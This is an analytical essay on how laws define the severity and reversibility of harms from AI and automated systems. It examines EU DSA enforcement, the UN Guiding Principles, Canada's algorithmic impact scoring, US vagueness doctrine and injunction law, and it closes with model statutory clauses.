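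To establish these failings, the Commission did not have to show how many buyers a product had injured or whether they would recover. AliExpress has 193 million users in the EU, according to the South China Morning Post's *EU fines AliExpress US$630 million over illegal products* (2026), more than four times the DSA's threshold. The duties applied because of that number, and the company breached them in how it studied and managed the risk. The Commission can prove such a breach from internal records and test purchases.

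The same evidence is much less useful for comparing one harm with another. Other laws already define an illegal toy, so the Commission did not have to decide what counted as harm. It would have no such standard if it accused a platform of underestimating a risk to civic discourse. The two fines therefore show that the Commission can punish a careless assessment of a well-defined risk, but they are weak evidence that it could punish a careful one that gave too little weight to permanence.

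Even a successful case can take a long time to change anything. On 26 October 2026 the Commission accepted Temu's plan for correcting its assessment (Euronews, *Temu falls into line as EU backs its action plan*, 2026). Temu must analyse risks on its own platform, use "reliable metrics", and examine whether its recommendations spread illegal goods (The Brussels Times, *EU forces Temu to act after €200m fine under European digital law*, 2026). It has four months to carry out the plan (EconoTimes, *EU Gives Temu Four Months to Carry Out Digital Services Act Plan*, 2026). That takes the case to late February 2027, almost 28 months after it began, and an AI developer might replace a model several times in that period.

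Whether Temu did enough to reduce the risk is a separate question. The European Commission criticised Temu's product checks, content moderation and penalties for sellers in *Commission preliminarily finds Temu in breach of the Digital Services Act*, published on 17 November 2026. Temu had itself identified toys, electronics and cosmetics as high-risk but did not prioritise them for physical checks, according to The Brussels Times' *Temu faces monumental fines as EU flags weak safeguards for unsafe products* (2026). A company's own assessment can thus become evidence against it, which helps the Commission but also gives companies a reason to describe risks in mild terms. If the preliminary finding becomes final, the fine could reach 6% of Temu's worldwide annual turnover.

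### The charge of vagueness

Companies complain that they cannot tell in advance what a term like "systemic risk" requires of them. Meta refused to sign the Code of Practice in July 2025, saying that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. The complaint has some merit, because a developer could assess every risk on the Code's list of examples and still learn later that the AI Office expected something else.

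Civil-society groups worry instead that vague terms give companies too much freedom. A coalition of them reviewed the first risk assessments that platforms published under the DSA and complained that the reports contained too little data for outsiders to check the conclusions. Both complaints can be right, because a careful company may spend heavily to guard against an unclear duty while a less careful one fills its report with generalities.

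Defenders reply that the law has to cover risks nobody could list in advance. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* makes this argument: because AI develops so quickly, signatories should read its terms in light of their purpose so that the chapter stays "effective, relevant, and future-proof". Companies also get warning before a fine, because the Commission must first send them preliminary findings and consider their answer. This is one reason the cases take so long.

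EU judges have so far been unsympathetic to companies challenging the DSA's approach. In November 2025 the General Court rejected Amazon's argument that marketplaces do not pose systemic risks. It held that the legislature had made no obvious error in deciding that platforms with more than 45 million users could pose them. Two months earlier the court ruled against the fashion retailer Zalando, which argued that the rules for counting users were too uncertain. Zalando could not separate the customers who had seen other sellers' products from those who had seen only its own, so the court let the Commission count all 83 million. Zalando's lawsuit weakens the argument that numerical thresholds would end disputes.

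The defenders' reply is convincing for the duty to carry out an assessment, since a company can always write down what it considered and why. It is less convincing for fines based on the assessment's conclusion. The Code could narrow this gap by requiring developers to estimate, for each risk they examine, how many people the harm might reach and how long it would take to undo. The AI Office could then compare the estimates with later events, and a developer that had estimated badly in good faith would at least know which figure to revise.

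In January 2026 the Commission opened proceedings after people used Grok, the chatbot built into X, to make sexualised images of real women and children. The proceedings concern whether X had properly assessed the risks before deploying Grok's features in the EU. The case could be a harder test of the DSA because X can delete an image from its own site within minutes but cannot delete the copies that other people have saved.

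## Canada's directive and the human-rights test: graded scales of reversibility

The EU rules call for companies and regulators to weigh how hard a harm is to reverse, but provide no scale. Most harms fall between fully reversible and permanent, so a law could grade them in steps and attach heavier duties to those that are harder to reverse. Canada's federal government has done this since 2019 for automated decisions about people, such as whether to grant a benefit or a visa. The United Nations had already treated reversibility as a matter of degree in its human-rights guidance for companies.

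### The UN's test of severity

The United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2011) set out what governments and companies should do to prevent and repair harm that business does to people's rights. The Human Rights Council endorsed them unanimously in June 2011, according to the United Nations' guide to the principles, *The corporate responsibility to respect human rights* (2011). The principles alone do not bind companies. Under them, a company should look for ways it might harm people's rights and, if it can't address them all at once, start with the most severe.

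Severity has three parts:

- Scale is how grave the harm is.
- Scope is how many people it affects.
- Irremediable character is how far it is impossible to restore victims to a position at least as good as the one they were in before.

Money counts as a remedy only if it can return victims to the position they were in before the harm, as a refund does for a customer that a pricing model overcharged.

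A harm can be severe on one factor alone. The case of the man who spent four months in jail after a false face match would count as severe, although the European Commission's draft guidance would exclude it for lack of scale. A leak of 10 million home addresses might be a minor nuisance to most of the people affected, but its scope could still make it severe.

All three invented incidents could therefore qualify, A and C because of their scope and B because some of the records are permanently lost. Because the test is so easy to meet, it would be a poor threshold for awarding damages. It suits the Guiding Principles because companies use it to decide which problems to work on first, and they can correct the order later if they get it wrong.

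The principles also give priority to harms that delay would make impossible to remedy. Suppose a hospital supplier finds that its software has corrupted some patient records, and the hospital overwrites its backups every seven days. The supplier should deal with the records before the backups are overwritten, even if it has a larger problem that will be just as easy to fix next month.

### HUDERIA and the OECD's guidance

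The Council of Europe, a 46-country human-rights organisation separate from the EU, has adapted the test to AI in a method called HUDERIA, which covers risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Council's committee on AI adopted the method in 2024 to support the organisation's AI treaty, but countries can use other methods.

An assessor using HUDERIA first studies the system and its setting, partly to decide whether the system needs a full assessment. The assessor consults people the system might affect, then judges each possible harm by its scale, scope, reversibility and probability, and plans how to reduce it. HUDERIA also covers democracy and the rule of law, so the assessor considers harms to institutions. If a court relied on a model that misquoted evidence, the assessor would consider the harm to defendants and whether the public could still trust the court's judgments.

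The OECD's 2018 due diligence guidance for business also applies the UN's three factors to other subjects, including the environment, bribery and consumer protection. For pollution, irremediable character means how far the land or water can recover. The OECD has since published guidance that applies the same process to companies that develop or use AI. Both can contribute, since the developer of a hiring model can test it for errors and an employer using it knows whether rejected applicants are ever reconsidered.

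HUDERIA and the OECD's guidance leave much of the weighing to the assessor. One assessor might call a wrongful job rejection reversible because the applicant can apply elsewhere, while another might call it irreversible because that job is gone. Canada's government tries to reduce this disagreement by giving each answer a number of points.

### The four levels in Canada's directive

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat sets rules for how the rest of the government manages itself. Its *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* applies to systems that federal departments use to make administrative decisions about people, or to help officials make them. These are decisions that affect someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. Examples in the Secretariat's *Overview 4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* include deciding who may enter Canada and whom to hire for the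 public service. The directive would therefore cover the hiring model in Incident C if a federal department used it, but not if a private employer did.

A department must place each system at one of four levels. The wording below is from the directive as it stood in April 2024, and the score ranges are from the Secretariat's May 2026 guidance.

| Level | Size of the impact | Permanence of the impact | Share of the maximum score |
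|---|---|---|---|
| I | Little or none | "reversible and brief" | 0–25% |
| II | Moderate | "likely reversible and short-term" | 26–50% |
| III | High | "difficult to reverse" and "ongoing" | 51–75% |
| IV | Very high | "irreversible and perpetual" | 76–100% |

Each level pairs a size of harm with a degree of permanence, so some decisions don't clearly fit any level. For example, wrongly detaining a traveller for two days is a grave but brief harm, while losing the only record of someone's school grades might be a small but permanent one.

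The April 2024 text mentioned permanence only to describe what decisions at each level "will often" lead to. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), a set of proposals from that November, made permanence part of each level's definition. It also added the setting in which the system operates and the sensitivity of its data as considerations.

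The Secretariat has since revised the directive, and its current guidance follows the same plan. An older version of the guidance for departments described reversibility and expected duration as the factors that distinguished the levels. The May 2026 version lists them alongside setting and data, which describes the scoring more accurately.

A higher level brings more duties. These were the main differences in the April 2024 text:

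| Duty | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review by outside experts | None | At least one | At least one | At least two |
| Notice that the department uses the system | None | Plain-language notice | Notice and a published description | Notice and a published description |
| Final decision | The system may make it | The system may make it | A human must make it | A human must make it |
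| Approval to operate | None | None | The department's deputy head | The Treasury Board |

At Level II and above, a department also had to explain a refusal to the person it refused. At Level I, it could publish a general explanation instead. At every level, it had to publish its assessment, test the system for bias and tell people how to challenge a decision. The November 2024 proposals would have required a notice at all four levels and approval by an assistant deputy minister at Levels I and II.

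### How the questionnaire produces a score

Departments find a system's level by filling in the questionnaire described in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. It has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points. Of those points, 55 come from questions about data, 52 from questions about the decision's impact, and 62 from questions about the project, the system, the algorithm and the type of decision.

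Another 41 questions, worth up to 77 points, concern precautions such as consultation, audit trails and privacy protection. A department that earns at least 80% of these points can deduct 15% from its risk score. For example, a system that scores 95 for risk, or 56% of the maximum, belongs at Level III. The deduction lowers its score to about 81, or 48%, which moves it to Level II. Under the April 2024 rules, a human did not have to make the final decision at that level.

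Some precautions justify the deduction better than others. A good appeals process makes a wrong decision easier to reverse, but an audit trail may only show how the department made a mistake it can no longer correct.

Reversibility has little effect on the total score. The questionnaire asks whether a decision's impacts are reversible and how long they will last. In published assessments, the mildest answer to each question scores 1 point. If the most serious answer scores 4, irreversible and perpetual impacts add 6 points more than reversible and brief ones, less than 4% of the maximum score. In one of those assessments, a department received 8 points because its system combined data from several sources and connected to other computer systems.

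Permanence alone can make a harm severe under the UN's test, but in Canada's questionnaire a permanent harm adds a few points, and low scores on unrelated questions can keep the total down.

The Secretariat makes this worse by telling departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know the answer to a question. A department that had never checked whether it could undo its decisions would record them as reversible. Under America's phone-outage rule, by contrast, a company that can't obtain certain figures must still report the outage.

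### One benefits model, two assessments

Canada's employment insurance pays people who have lost their jobs. When new information about a claim arrives, an official may have to recalculate the payments. The department faces about 300,000 of these recalculations a year, a number that rose above 1.7 million during the pandemic. The department trained a model to predict whether recalculating an old claim would raise the payment, lower it or leave it the same, so that it could close the claims where nothing would change.

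Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* places this project at Level I. The same official had filled in an earlier version of the questionnaire for a very similar project, which the department's earlier assessment placed at Level II.

| Question | Earlier assessment | Later assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Are the impacts reversible? | Reversible: 1 point | Reversible: 1 point |
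| How long will they last? | Brief: 1 point | Brief: 1 point |
| Is there intense public scrutiny or frequent litigation? | Yes: 3 points | No: 0 points |
| Does the system replace a human decision? | Yes: 3 points | Partly: 2 points |
| Does it connect to other computer systems? | No: 0 points | Yes: 4 points |
| Total risk score | 27 | 30 |
| Level | II | I |

In the later assessment, the two answers about permanence accounted for 2 of the 30 points, and questions about data for 18. The precautions earned 29 points, too few for a deduction, so the final score was also 30. If the department had called the impacts irreversible and perpetual, the score would have risen by 6 points to 36, which is 21% of the current 169-point scale and still Level I.

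The later project scored more points but was placed at a lower level, probably because the newer questionnaire has more questions and so a higher maximum score. The move to Level I removed the duties to have an expert review the system and to post a notice about it, although the answers on reversibility had not changed.

The department had some grounds for calling the impacts reversible. An official recalculates the claim if a person asks about their file, and there is a process for challenging the decision, but the person has to start either one. In the worst case, the model closes the claim of someone who was owed more money. The earlier assessment estimated the loss at $300 for the median claim and $900 on average. A person who doesn't know that a model closed their file has little reason to ask about it. Because the low score put the system at Level I, the department did not have to post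 a notice that might have prompted them to ask and get the error reversed.

The written reasons don't address this problem. The earlier assessment explained that the project was a single exercise on old claims with no effect on current or future ones, which is at least an argument that the impacts would be brief. In the later one, the department justified its answers with two sentences about reducing the backlog and freeing officials for more important cases, and repeated them in reply to five other questions.

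Neither assessment covered how many people the model might harm. If it wrongly closed 5,000 claims at an average loss of $900, claimants would lose $4.5 million, but the score would be the same as if it had wrongly closed one claim. The UN's test would reflect this difference in its measure of scope.

### Evidence on completion and consistency

Departments were slow to submit assessments. Research Money's *New algorithmic assessment tool promotes responsible use of AI in government* cited a Globe and Mail report that only one had been submitted, by the Treasury Board itself. By December 2023 the immigration department alone had published seven, according to its reply to a parliamentary question (Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada, *CIMM*, 2023). Kaye's *How Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment Process and Algorithm Has Evolved* reported in August 2024 that the department accounted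 for nearly half of all published assessments.

It is harder to say what share of the required assessments departments have completed, because a list of AI systems doesn't show how many of them must be assessed. Western News (2024) cited a researchers' register of 303 uses of AI in Canadian government agencies, and the federal government's own register, published in November 2025, lists 409 systems. But according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, departments have to assess only systems that make or support administrative decisions, so a tool that summarises meetings needs no assessment.

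*Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) found that departments use 86% of the 409 systems internally, to make their work more efficient. The number that need assessments is not simply the remaining 57 or so, because internal systems can also affect the public. The benefits model was a tool for reducing an internal workload, and it still affected what claimants received. Dividing the number of published assessments by 409 would therefore understate compliance, and dividing by 57 could overstate it.

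A Treasury Board official conceded to Kaye that the quality of the assessments also varies. Departments don't have to work with his team when they fill in the questionnaire, and in the early years they often left it to their IT staff, who would know where the data came from but might know much less about how losing a benefit for two months affects a family.

*Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems* (2023) criticised another published assessment for opening with subjective yes-or-no questions, such as whether the stakes are very high, and leaving no room to elaborate. The benefits assessments show that room to elaborate isn't enough. The questionnaire asked for reasons on reversibility, but the department could fill the space with unrelated text.

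Outside review has been patchy too. Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada uses a system to sort temporary visa applications from people overseas. Its *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* for the system comes with an expert review from 2018, a year before the directive took effect, and the department acknowledges that the review does not cover everything the directive calls for.

*Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) compared this assessment with visa applicants' Reddit posts and found that waiting and delay had serious consequences which the assessment did not adequately capture. The questionnaire covers how long the impacts of a decision last, but an applicant can also be harmed before there is a decision. For example, an applicant might miss a sister's wedding because a visa arrives a week late. People who post on Reddit about their visas are probably more frustrated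 than most applicants, so the study can't show how common such harm is. It is better evidence that the questionnaire leaves out a kind of permanent loss.

None of these studies had independent assessors rescore the same systems, so they can't show how often departments score themselves too low. In the two benefits assessments, one official gave different answers about public scrutiny for similar projects, which is a reason to worry about consistency but doesn't show how common the problem is. The Secretariat could measure consistency by having two independent teams score 50 randomly chosen systems and comparing their levels with the departments' own. Its 2024 review of the directive aimed to increase and verify compliance and proposed signed compliance reports, but a signature wouldn't show whether a second assessor would reach the same score.

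### Grading by the body under assessment

A graded scale handles intermediate cases better than a single threshold. Where the EU AI Act has a single test of irreversible disruption, a graded rule could require a short report for a three-day disruption, an investigation for a three-week one and an outside review for permanent damage. Someone who misjudged the permanence of a harm by one step would get only some of the duties wrong.

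Graded levels also create more boundaries to argue over. In Canada, a score of 42 out of 169 points puts a system at Level I, and 44 puts it at Level II. A department can move a system across that line by changing its answer to a single question, and the level determines whether an outside expert reviews the system.

The department has a reason to prefer the lower answer, because a low score saves it time and exposes it to less criticism. There is still a good case for letting it fill in the questionnaire, because its staff know how the system works and what happens after a decision, which an outsider might need weeks to find out. Publishing the answers offers some protection, since anyone can notice a reason that doesn't fit the question.

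Expert review is a weaker protection than it seems, because the Government of Canada's (2025) guide to peer review requires it only for Levels II to IV. The November 2024 proposals would have had experts examine the questionnaire as well as the system, but still only from Level II. Experts would therefore never see a Level II system that its department had wrongly placed at Level I. Random checks of Level I assessments would catch some of these errors at a modest cost.

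To keep low scores elsewhere from offsetting a permanent harm, the Secretariat could also place any system with irreversible and serious impacts at Level III or above, whatever its total score, and give an unknown answer the same score as the worst answer. The question about reversibility could ask for facts that a reviewer can check: how an affected person would learn of an error, who has the power to correct it, and how long the last 20 corrections took.

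## What the criteria catch and what they cost to enforce

Canada's questionnaire grades every system it covers, but most laws set a threshold that a harm either meets or doesn't. The table below applies six severity criteria to the three invented incidents: the three-day delay in paying 4 million people (A), the destruction of 300,000 civil-registry records (B), and the hiring model that wrongly screened out 2 million applicants over two years (C). Each cell gives the word or number that decides the result.

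| Criterion | A: late payments | B: lost records | C: hiring model |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Excluded: $1 billion | Excluded: $1 billion | Excluded: "single incident" |
| S. 2938 | Clear: "reliability" | Clear: "deviates" | Arguable: "significant erosion" |
| ARCH Act | Arguable: "significant" | Arguable: "disruption" | Excluded: "critical infrastructure" |
| EU serious incident | Excluded: "irreversible" | Arguable: "critical infrastructure" | Arguable: "fundamental rights" |
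| User-minute count | Clear: 900,000 | Arguable: "outage" | Excluded: "outage" |
| Canada's scale | Excluded: "brief" | Arguable: "irreversible" | Arguable: "difficult to reverse" |

The comparison is about severity, so it assumes each law covers the kind of system involved, although the user-minute rule applies only to phone networks and Canada's scale only to federal decisions. For Canada, a harm counts here if it fits the description of Level III or above, where a human must make the final decision.

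Only three of the 18 results clearly catch the incident. Two come from parts of S. 2938 that require hardly any harm. "Reliability" would also cover a payment system that failed for a minute, and "deviates" would cover an agent that deleted one duplicate record against instructions. The third comes from the user-minute count, which measures severity. Incident A totals about 17 billion user-minutes, roughly 19,000 times the threshold. The same count works badly for Incident B because someone whose birth record has vanished may not notice until they apply for a passport, and it is hard to say when their "outage" began.

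No criterion clearly covers Incident C, even though it denied 2 million people a fair chance at a job. In the three rows where it might qualify, somebody would have to interpret a phrase such as "significant erosion", which would add to the cost of enforcement.

### Fair notice and the vagueness doctrine

American courts can declare a law void for vagueness. The Constitution forbids the government to take someone's life, liberty or property without due process of law, and due process includes a fair chance to find out what the law forbids. A law must also give officials enough guidance to keep them from enforcing it arbitrarily.

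Courts allow some laws to be vaguer than others. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Hoffman Estates v. Flipside, Hoffman Estates* (1982). An Illinois village required shops to get a licence before selling items "designed or marketed for use with illegal cannabis or drugs". A shop called The Flipside challenged the ordinance before the village had enforced it, and lost. The Court explained that economic regulation can be less precise because businesses can read the law before they act and can often ask an agency what it means. Laws with civil penalties can also be vaguer because a misunderstanding does less damage, and a requirement that the person acted intentionally can make up for some vagueness. But the Court demands more clarity from a law that might discourage people from exercising free speech or another constitutional right.

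Most of this helps a government that regulates AI developers. A company with $500 million in revenue has lawyers to read the statute, so a civil duty to report "significant" disruptions would probably survive a court challenge. A rule against AI systems that manipulate voters would face a stricter test, because it could discourage lawful political speech.

In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down a clause in a federal sentencing law as too vague. The law raised the sentence for illegal gun possession from a maximum of 10 years to a minimum of 15 if the offender had three convictions for violent felonies. The clause counted as violent any crime involving "a serious potential risk of physical injury to another". Judges had to imagine the ordinary version of a crime and decide whether it was risky enough, but they could not tell, for example, whether the ordinary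 burglar enters an occupied house at night or an empty one by day. After four earlier attempts to make sense of the clause, the Court rejected it because it left judges uncertain about both how to measure the risk and how much risk was enough. The Court did not doubt that laws may apply a phrase like "substantial risk" to what a person actually did.

By that reasoning, the ARCH Act's "significant" disruption is less open to a vagueness challenge than it looks. A court would apply the word to a real blackout and could establish how long it lasted and how many people it affected. SB 1047's catch-all clause would have made developers imagine "other grave harms" before releasing a model and decide whether they were of "comparable severity", which is closer to what judges had to do in *Johnson*.

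The Court also warned that a list of examples can make an open phrase less clear. "Shades of red" is clear enough by itself, but confusing at the end of a list that includes light pink and navy blue. SB 1047's catch-all clause might well have survived a challenge, because the bill's main penalties were civil and its list was more coherent, with nearly every item requiring mass casualties or $500 million in damage.

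A civil penalty may still face a strict vagueness test. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Sessions v. Dimaya* (2018), a lawful permanent resident faced deportation after two burglary convictions, under a clause much like the one in *Johnson*. The government asked for a looser standard because deportation is a civil matter. Four justices applied the strict one because deportation is so severe. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who supplied the fifth vote, doubted that civil laws should get a weaker test, since they now regularly impose "penalties far more severe than those found in many criminal statutes", including confiscatory fines and the loss of a professional licence. Rice's *Reforming Variable Vagueness* also calls the categories in *Hoffman Estates* blunt.

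No majority adopted Gorsuch's view, so courts still give civil laws more latitude. But a developer facing the ARCH Act's unlimited penalty, or the FRONTIER Act's penalty of $10 million a day for defying a suspension order, would have good reason to cite Gorsuch.

A law can also be constitutional but very expensive to follow. According to *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, some companies do more than a law requires when they cannot tell which models it covers, and others do too little and face legal consequences. As a result, the public is less protected and there is more litigation. An unclear definition of harm would have the same effects.

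### Baselines and causes

S. 2938 sets no baseline for "erosion", and without one even a fixed percentage would not settle a case. Suppose a country has 100,000 proofreaders, and their number was falling by 2% a year before a new model came out and falls by 5% a year afterwards. After four years about 81,000 remain, 19% below the starting level but only 12% below where the old trend would have led. If "significant" meant 15%, the decline would qualify when measured from the starting level but not when measured against the old trend.

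An American law that forbade grocers to charge an "unjust or unreasonable rate" had a similar gap, because it named no price to compare with. The Supreme Court struck it down in 1921, and later cited that decision in *Johnson* to show that a few obvious violations do not make a vague law constitutional. A thousand dollars for a pound of sugar would plainly have been unreasonable, but grocers couldn't know how low a price had to be to be legal.

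A legislature could solve most of this problem for jobs by naming an official statistic and a period for measuring the earlier trend. Civil liberties are harder, because no statistical agency publishes a yearly figure for freedom of speech. A narrower measure, such as the number of people whom police identified by face recognition at protests, would be easier to check but would leave out most of what "civil liberties" covers.

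After measuring the fall, a regulator has to trace it to a particular model, which is hard when employers could have used any of several. Courts have occasionally dealt with this kind of problem by dividing the damages. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), a woman blamed her illness on a drug her mother had taken during pregnancy, but she could not identify the manufacturer. California's Supreme Court let her sue several manufacturers and made each potentially liable according to its market share.

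If a court divided damages by market share for AI too, a developer with 30% of the market for bookkeeping models would pay 30% of the damages. But the drug makers had all sold the same drug, whereas one model may do far more of a bookkeeper's work than another. A bigger difficulty is that market share does not explain why a developer should owe damages at all. The drug was allegedly defective, but a model that does bookkeeping well is working as intended.

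Casualty thresholds also require proof of causation, but a single event usually leaves evidence, such as chat logs, that investigators can trace to one model.

### How courts judge permanence

Courts already have to judge permanence whenever someone asks for a preliminary injunction, an order that restrains a defendant until the case is over. The standard test comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc* (2008). The applicant must show that:

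- it is likely to win the case;
- it is likely to suffer irreparable harm without the order;
- the balance of hardships favours it;
- the order would be in the public interest.

Harm is generally irreparable if a later award of money could not make up for it. By that standard, the late wages in Incident A are reparable and the lost registry entries in Incident B are not.

*Winter* also suggests how to handle harm that may be permanent but can't yet be confirmed as such. Environmental groups wanted to restrict the Navy's sonar training off southern California, arguing that it could injure whales and dolphins. The lower courts had accepted a "possibility" of irreparable harm as enough. The Supreme Court required such harm to be likely, because an injunction is an extraordinary remedy. A reporting duty is much less burdensome than an injunction, so it can use the lower standard of a reasonable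 possibility. A penalty should require more than a likelihood, because the facts should be known by the time a court imposes it.

The test is good evidence that judges can apply a permanence criterion without a number, but *Winter* itself is weaker evidence because the Court never decided whether the harm to marine mammals was irreparable. It held that the Navy's need to train its sailors outweighed any such harm. The district court had found a "near certainty" of irreparable harm, while the Navy said that 40 years of training had not produced one documented injury to a marine mammal in those waters.

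The judges in that case also had scientific studies, sworn statements and a 293-page environmental assessment, and each side pointed out weaknesses in the other's evidence. A developer that has just learned of a corrupted database may have two or three days and no opposing side to challenge its evidence. A judge who is wrong about permanence can also lift the injunction later, so the test is a reasonable model for temporarily suspending an AI system but a poor one for damages.

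### Missing data and officials' discretion

Breadth criteria often require data that nobody has collected, such as the number of wrongful rejections in Incident C. Sampling could give a rough answer cheaply. Suppose the model assessed 20 million people, and experts find 40 wrongful rejections in a random sample of 400 applications. The best estimate is 2 million wrongful rejections, with a margin of error of about 600,000. That is too imprecise for dividing up compensation, but it is enough to show that the total passed 100,000.

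The experts would still need to agree on what makes a rejection wrongful. They would also need the applications, which employers may have deleted. A law that uses a breadth criterion should therefore require companies to keep records from the start, which costs money even if no incident happens.

Open wording also gives officials power. In *Hoffman Estates*, the village's attorney, president and police chief were unsure whether the ordinance covered certain items, and they relied heavily on the judgment of police officers. The Court acknowledged the risk of discriminatory enforcement but would not strike down an ordinance that nobody had yet enforced. Under an AI law, an official who disliked a developer's rules on political content could call them an erosion of civil liberties. The official's successor could disagree, and a company that had relied on the first reading would have to start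 again.

Numerical thresholds limit this discretion but do not remove it. An official cannot count 40 deaths as 51, but can still choose which incidents to investigate and how thoroughly to look for a model's involvement.

### The costs of a count

Developers usually have to apply a casualty threshold before any harm has occurred, and forecasts can differ widely. Suppose a developer wants to know whether its model could help someone release chlorine in a railway station. One expert predicts that 30 people would be killed or seriously injured and another predicts 80, because they disagree about the ventilation and how quickly people would leave. Only the second estimate meets SB 53's threshold.

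Counting can be difficult afterwards as well. If 50 people have died or suffered serious injuries and one more has a broken wrist, a billion-dollar company has a strong incentive to dispute whether that injury is "serious". Counting indirect deaths requires a baseline, just as measuring erosion does. Suppose an AI fault disrupts a region's hospitals for a week and 140 patients die, compared with about 100 in a normal week. The best estimate is 40 extra deaths, but the true figure could easily be 20 or 60 because weekly deaths vary, and nobody can say which patients would have lived.

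A company can also design its services to stay below a reporting threshold. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* applies Goodhart's Law, the idea that a measure stops being useful once people treat it as a target, to thresholds based on computing power. A threshold for outages has the same weakness. A developer could split a national service into 20 regional ones so that no single outage was large enough to report. The split might make the service more robust, or the same failure might still happen as 20 smaller outages.

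Even so, a numerical threshold usually causes fewer disputes than an open-ended term like "significant". Most incidents fall far below 50 casualties, and the developer and the regulator will quickly agree that those don't meet the threshold. They could argue about whether the harm was "significant" in almost any serious case.

### Precise rules and open standards

Legal economists call a legal command a rule if its content is settled in advance, as with "more than 50 people". They call it a standard if a court or regulator supplies most of its content afterwards, as with "significant disruption". In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) argued that rules usually cost more to write, because someone has to do the research first. Standards tend to cost more to use, both for people deciding how to act and for the courts that judge them later. People are also more likely to follow the law when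 a rule makes it cheaper to find out what the law requires.

The better choice therefore depends on how often people will need the definition. Suppose it would take $10 million of research to replace "significant" with a good numerical test, and the open word costs $100,000 in extra advice each time someone has to apply it. The rule becomes cheaper after 100 uses. If 15 developers each assess four models a year, they will consult the definition 60 times a year, and the rule will pay for itself in less than two years. In this example, a legislature that counted only lawsuits over AI disasters, which will hopefully be rare, would wrongly choose the standard.

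A rule that is cheap to enforce can still miss serious harm. For example, a law that counts only blackouts longer than 24 hours misses a 20-hour blackout in freezing weather. For some harms, nobody yet knows what a sensible rule would be. Ten million dollars might be enough to study power cuts, which utilities have recorded for decades, but it would not settle how much a model may change a labour market before the change counts as erosion. For those harms, a standard makes sense until there is better evidence, provided that little depends on it.

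### Ways to narrow an open term

A list of examples is the simplest remedy. It works if the examples share a feature that readers can recognise. Most of the European Commission's examples of irreversible disruption, for instance, involve something that takes a long time to replace. A list is more helpful if it also includes cases that do not count. "A blackout of three weeks, but not one of three hours" leaves a wide range of blackouts undecided, but it settles more than either example would alone. A closed list, like the one in Britain's emergency law, gives the clearest notice but will miss any service that nobody thought to include.

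Numerical proxies replace a term such as "significant" with something people can measure, such as hours without service. They need a rule for adding up repeated failures, and the phone-outage rule has none. They also go out of date. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, dealt with this by pairing a broad description of dangerous models with a temporary numerical test, to apply until the Commerce Department wrote a better one. A law on AI harms could do the same, with a figure of 24 hours that applies until an agency replaces it.

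Deeming rules are most useful for permanence, because they can replace a prediction with a deadline. A law could treat records as permanently lost if nobody has restored them within 90 days. This presumption will sometimes be wrong, since an old backup may turn up on day 100. When money is at stake, a developer should therefore be able to rebut it, which the EU's Article 7 does not allow.

Agency rules can add detail that a legislature has no time to work out. In *Hoffman Estates* the Court said such rules will often sufficiently clarify an uncertain standard, especially in economic regulation. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* adds that agencies have more expertise than legislators and can update their rules faster, but that companies have more ways to challenge those rules in court. Federal courts no longer defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute, so if Congress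 wants an agency to decide what "significant" means, it should say so in the statute. Congress could also let a developer ask the agency about a specific case and rely on the answer. In *Hoffman Estates*, the Flipside could have asked its village for an interpretive rule instead of suing.

Legislatures can also reserve open terms for studies and reports, where a misreading does the least damage. This can still lead to litigation if people can sue over whether a study is necessary. Federal agencies must prepare a detailed statement before any major action "significantly affecting" the environment, and the sonar dispute began after the Navy decided that its exercises would have no significant effect. The case reached the Supreme Court within two years, even though the law required only a study. It is safer to make the study compulsory and use the open term only to describe its subject, as S.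 2938 does with its yearly updates for Congress.

The other danger is that a later law borrows the definition. The clause in *Dimaya* was in the federal criminal code, and immigration law had adopted it by cross-reference, so a definition written for criminal law determined whether people could stay in the country. A study clause should state that its definitions apply only to the study.

### One clause in three versions

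The following drafts cover the same kinds of harm with three different legal consequences. The figures are illustrative, and a legislature should set its own from records of past failures. The first version orders a study:

> Each year, the Secretary shall report to Congress on how advanced AI systems have caused, or could cause, widespread or lasting harm to people's access to money, work, essential services or public records. This description applies only to this section.

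The terms "widespread" and "lasting" are as vague as "significant erosion", but no company has to act on them, and the Secretary can use them to include harms that nobody yet knows how to measure.

The second version creates a reporting duty:

> A developer shall notify the Office within 72 hours of having reason to believe that its model contributed to an event, or to repeated events with the same apparent cause, in which:
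>
> (a) a listed service was unavailable or late for at least 100,000 people for at least 24 hours;
>
> (b) official records about at least 10,000 people disappeared or became unusable, and their keeper has not confirmed that it can restore them; or
>
> (c) a fault may have changed decisions about work, credit or public benefits for at least 100,000 people.
>
> A developer that cannot rule out that an event reached these numbers shall report it.

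The developer has to apply the criteria with incomplete facts, so they use numbers instead of "widespread" and an unconfirmed backup instead of "lasting". The duty still covers events that turn out to be harmless, because it counts people whom a fault may have affected and requires a report when data is missing, as the phone-outage rule does. An unnecessary report takes the developer a few days of staff time, while a missing one could leave the Office unaware of a fault that is still doing damage.

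The third version imposes a penalty:

> A developer is liable for a civil penalty if it knowingly or recklessly failed to take a precaution that the Office's rules required, and that failure caused (a) a listed service to stop for at least 1 million people for at least seven consecutive days, or (b) the permanent loss of official records about at least 100,000 people. A loss is permanent if the keeper of the records has not restored them within 90 days, unless the developer proves that the keeper can still restore them within a year.

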